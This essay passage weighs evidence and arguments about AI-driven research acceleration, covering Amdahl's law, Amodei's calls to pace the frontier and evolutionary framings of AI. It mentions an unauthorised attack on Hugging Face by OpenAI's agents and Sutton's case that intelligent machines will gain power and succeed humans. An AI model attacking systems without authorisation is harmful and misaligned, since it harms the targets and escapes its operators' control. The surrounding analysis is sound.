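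In another test, agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between poor and perfect supervision. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and $18,000 of computing. They devised every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

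Choosing what to work on is the part of research that people still do best. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked models what they would have done next. By April 2026, another copy of Claude, acting as judge, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. The researchers were easy to beat in these cases because they had all chosen badly. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time.

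The remaining human work matters a great deal because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Favaro and Clark apply to their own company. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest alone, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

To take invented figures, if AI does 80 per cent of the work (p) and does it 8 times as fast (s), the overall speed-up is 1/(0.2 + 0.1), or about 3.3. Even if AI did its share instantly, the speed-up could not exceed 5. If people kept only 5 per cent of the work, the limit would be 20. Anthropic has already met one such limit, because its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. Good avoided the problem by defining his machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so human work would not slow it down. A machine that surpasses people at nearly everything could bring a large but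 limited acceleration.

Favaro and Clark also report that the length of task AI systems can complete has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven. This growth is exponential, and it would be faster than exponential only if the doubling time kept shrinking. The doubling time has shrunk once in these figures, and larger budgets and more computing could explain that just as well as any contribution from the models themselves.

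Later evidence is mixed. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, although the company's own models made the ratings. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety and capability report published with that model, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI. In the same month, Cunningham and other researchers judged the feedback loops not currently strong enough. These findings are compatible. An AI system can lead a quarter of the work without doubling the overall pace, because the parts it does not speed up limit the total gain (Amdahl's law). Claude's share has risen quickly, however, and may soon be higher.

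Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that AI models must improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The first of his two reasons, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026), was that recursive self-improvement is "starting to happen" across the industry, though not yet autonomously. The second, which Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* (2026) also reports, was the unauthorised attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

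Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes the dangers worse but objects to leaving the remedy to the people who are winning it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a $30 trillion market. Such a company gains from the belief that its product may soon improve itself, which is a good reason to want outside measurements. This financial interest is a weaker objection to the September paper on an intelligence explosion by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki, Clark and others, since neither Hinton nor Bengio runs a company that sells AI models.

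Karpf also writes that nothing about the AI future is inevitable, and Amodei largely agrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" and says the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and that Anthropic still races towards superintelligence, which makes others race too.

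Amodei's proposal makes sense only if Vinge was wrong about competition. Favaro and Clark explain how hard it would be to prove him wrong. A company that stopped alone would hand the lead to another, and a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. They think a verified pause is possible in principle and say Anthropic would expect to join one. Teilhard could not have offered to pause the growth of the noosphere, because he believed the pressure of a closed planet would drive humanity together whatever anyone decided.

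### AI in evolutionary language

Some writers still present the arrival of AI as the next stage of evolution. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, describes it as a shift from replication to design. Living things reproduce without knowing how they work, just as parents can have a child without understanding the brain. A designer who understands a machine can change one part on purpose and put the change into every copy at once. This adds to Good's argument by explaining why machines might improve much faster than any species.

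In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton placed this transition in a series that runs from dust to stars, planets, life and designed beings. The series sounds like Teilhard's, and it gives no more reason to expect the last step than Teilhard's did, since stars and animals arose by different processes. Sutton's case for expecting machines to succeed us rests instead on claims about politics, research and power. He argues that no authority speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence operates, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

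Today's AI systems fit the word "design" only loosely. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, points out that engineers cannot take a trained neural network apart and modify its components, because nobody understands what they do. Training on a new task also tends to destroy what the network learned before. Erden compares this with twentieth-century evolutionary biology, which explained how genes spread but said little about how bodies develop, and hopes that later work on development will suggest better ways to build AI. Here evolution is a source of engineering ideas, which researchers can test by building a system that learns a second task without losing the first. Erden says this makes an AI singularity a "grounded prospect". But identifying what present systems lack doesn't show that anyone will supply it, or that runaway improvement would follow.

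The vocabulary can also outrun the measurements. Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, divide the history of AI into eras with names such as Paleozoic and Mesozoic, separated by phase transitions. They take the pattern from punctuated equilibrium, the theory that species change little for long periods and then change quickly. Unlike most people who borrow these terms, they offer a definition. Let pᵢ be the share of use that goes to each combination of AI system and setting. The spread of use is the entropy

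H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and a phase transition occurs when H rises faster than some critical rate.

They name no critical rate and leave the full calibration to future work, yet they say that the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 dramatically exceeded it. Their definition may not cover the events they mean. If ten products each have 10 per cent of the use, H is 2.30. If one of them then takes 91 per cent and the others keep 1 per cent each, H falls to 0.50. A sudden takeover by a single product would therefore count as the opposite of a phase transition. They also cite a measured acceleration in AI capabilities around April 2024, from about 8 to about 15 points a year on a combined index. Their theory describes a long standstill, however, and capabilities were already rising steadily before the acceleration.

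Their forecast is nearly the reverse of Good's. They argue that very large models lose the trust of institutions and cost too much, so groups of smaller, specialised models will often do better. Both the increasingly intelligent machines in Good's forecast and these specialised models could be called the next step in evolution, so the label doesn't help us choose between the forecasts.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, makes a more serious attempt to connect AI with the joining of units. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) he describes an experiment that begins with short strings of random code. The computer repeatedly picks two strings, connects them, runs them as one program that can rewrite itself, and separates them again. After millions of rounds, programs that copy themselves appear and take over, although the experiment doesn't reward copying. He concludes that merging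 produces new complexity in computers as it did in cells, and he sees people and AI as the latest parts to combine.

The experiment supports the first half of this, at least for simple programs. It doesn't show that people and AI systems are merging, which would require the kind of evidence Rainey asks for, such as shared inheritance. In 2026 Agüera y Arcas, the sociologist James Evans and the philosopher Benjamin Bratton argued that the next intelligence explosion would be spread over many people and machines, whereas Good had imagined a single superior mind. Unlike Good's version, theirs depends on people and machines joining together, so its defenders have to show that a mixed society of people and agents keeps improving faster than the best single system could with the same computing power.
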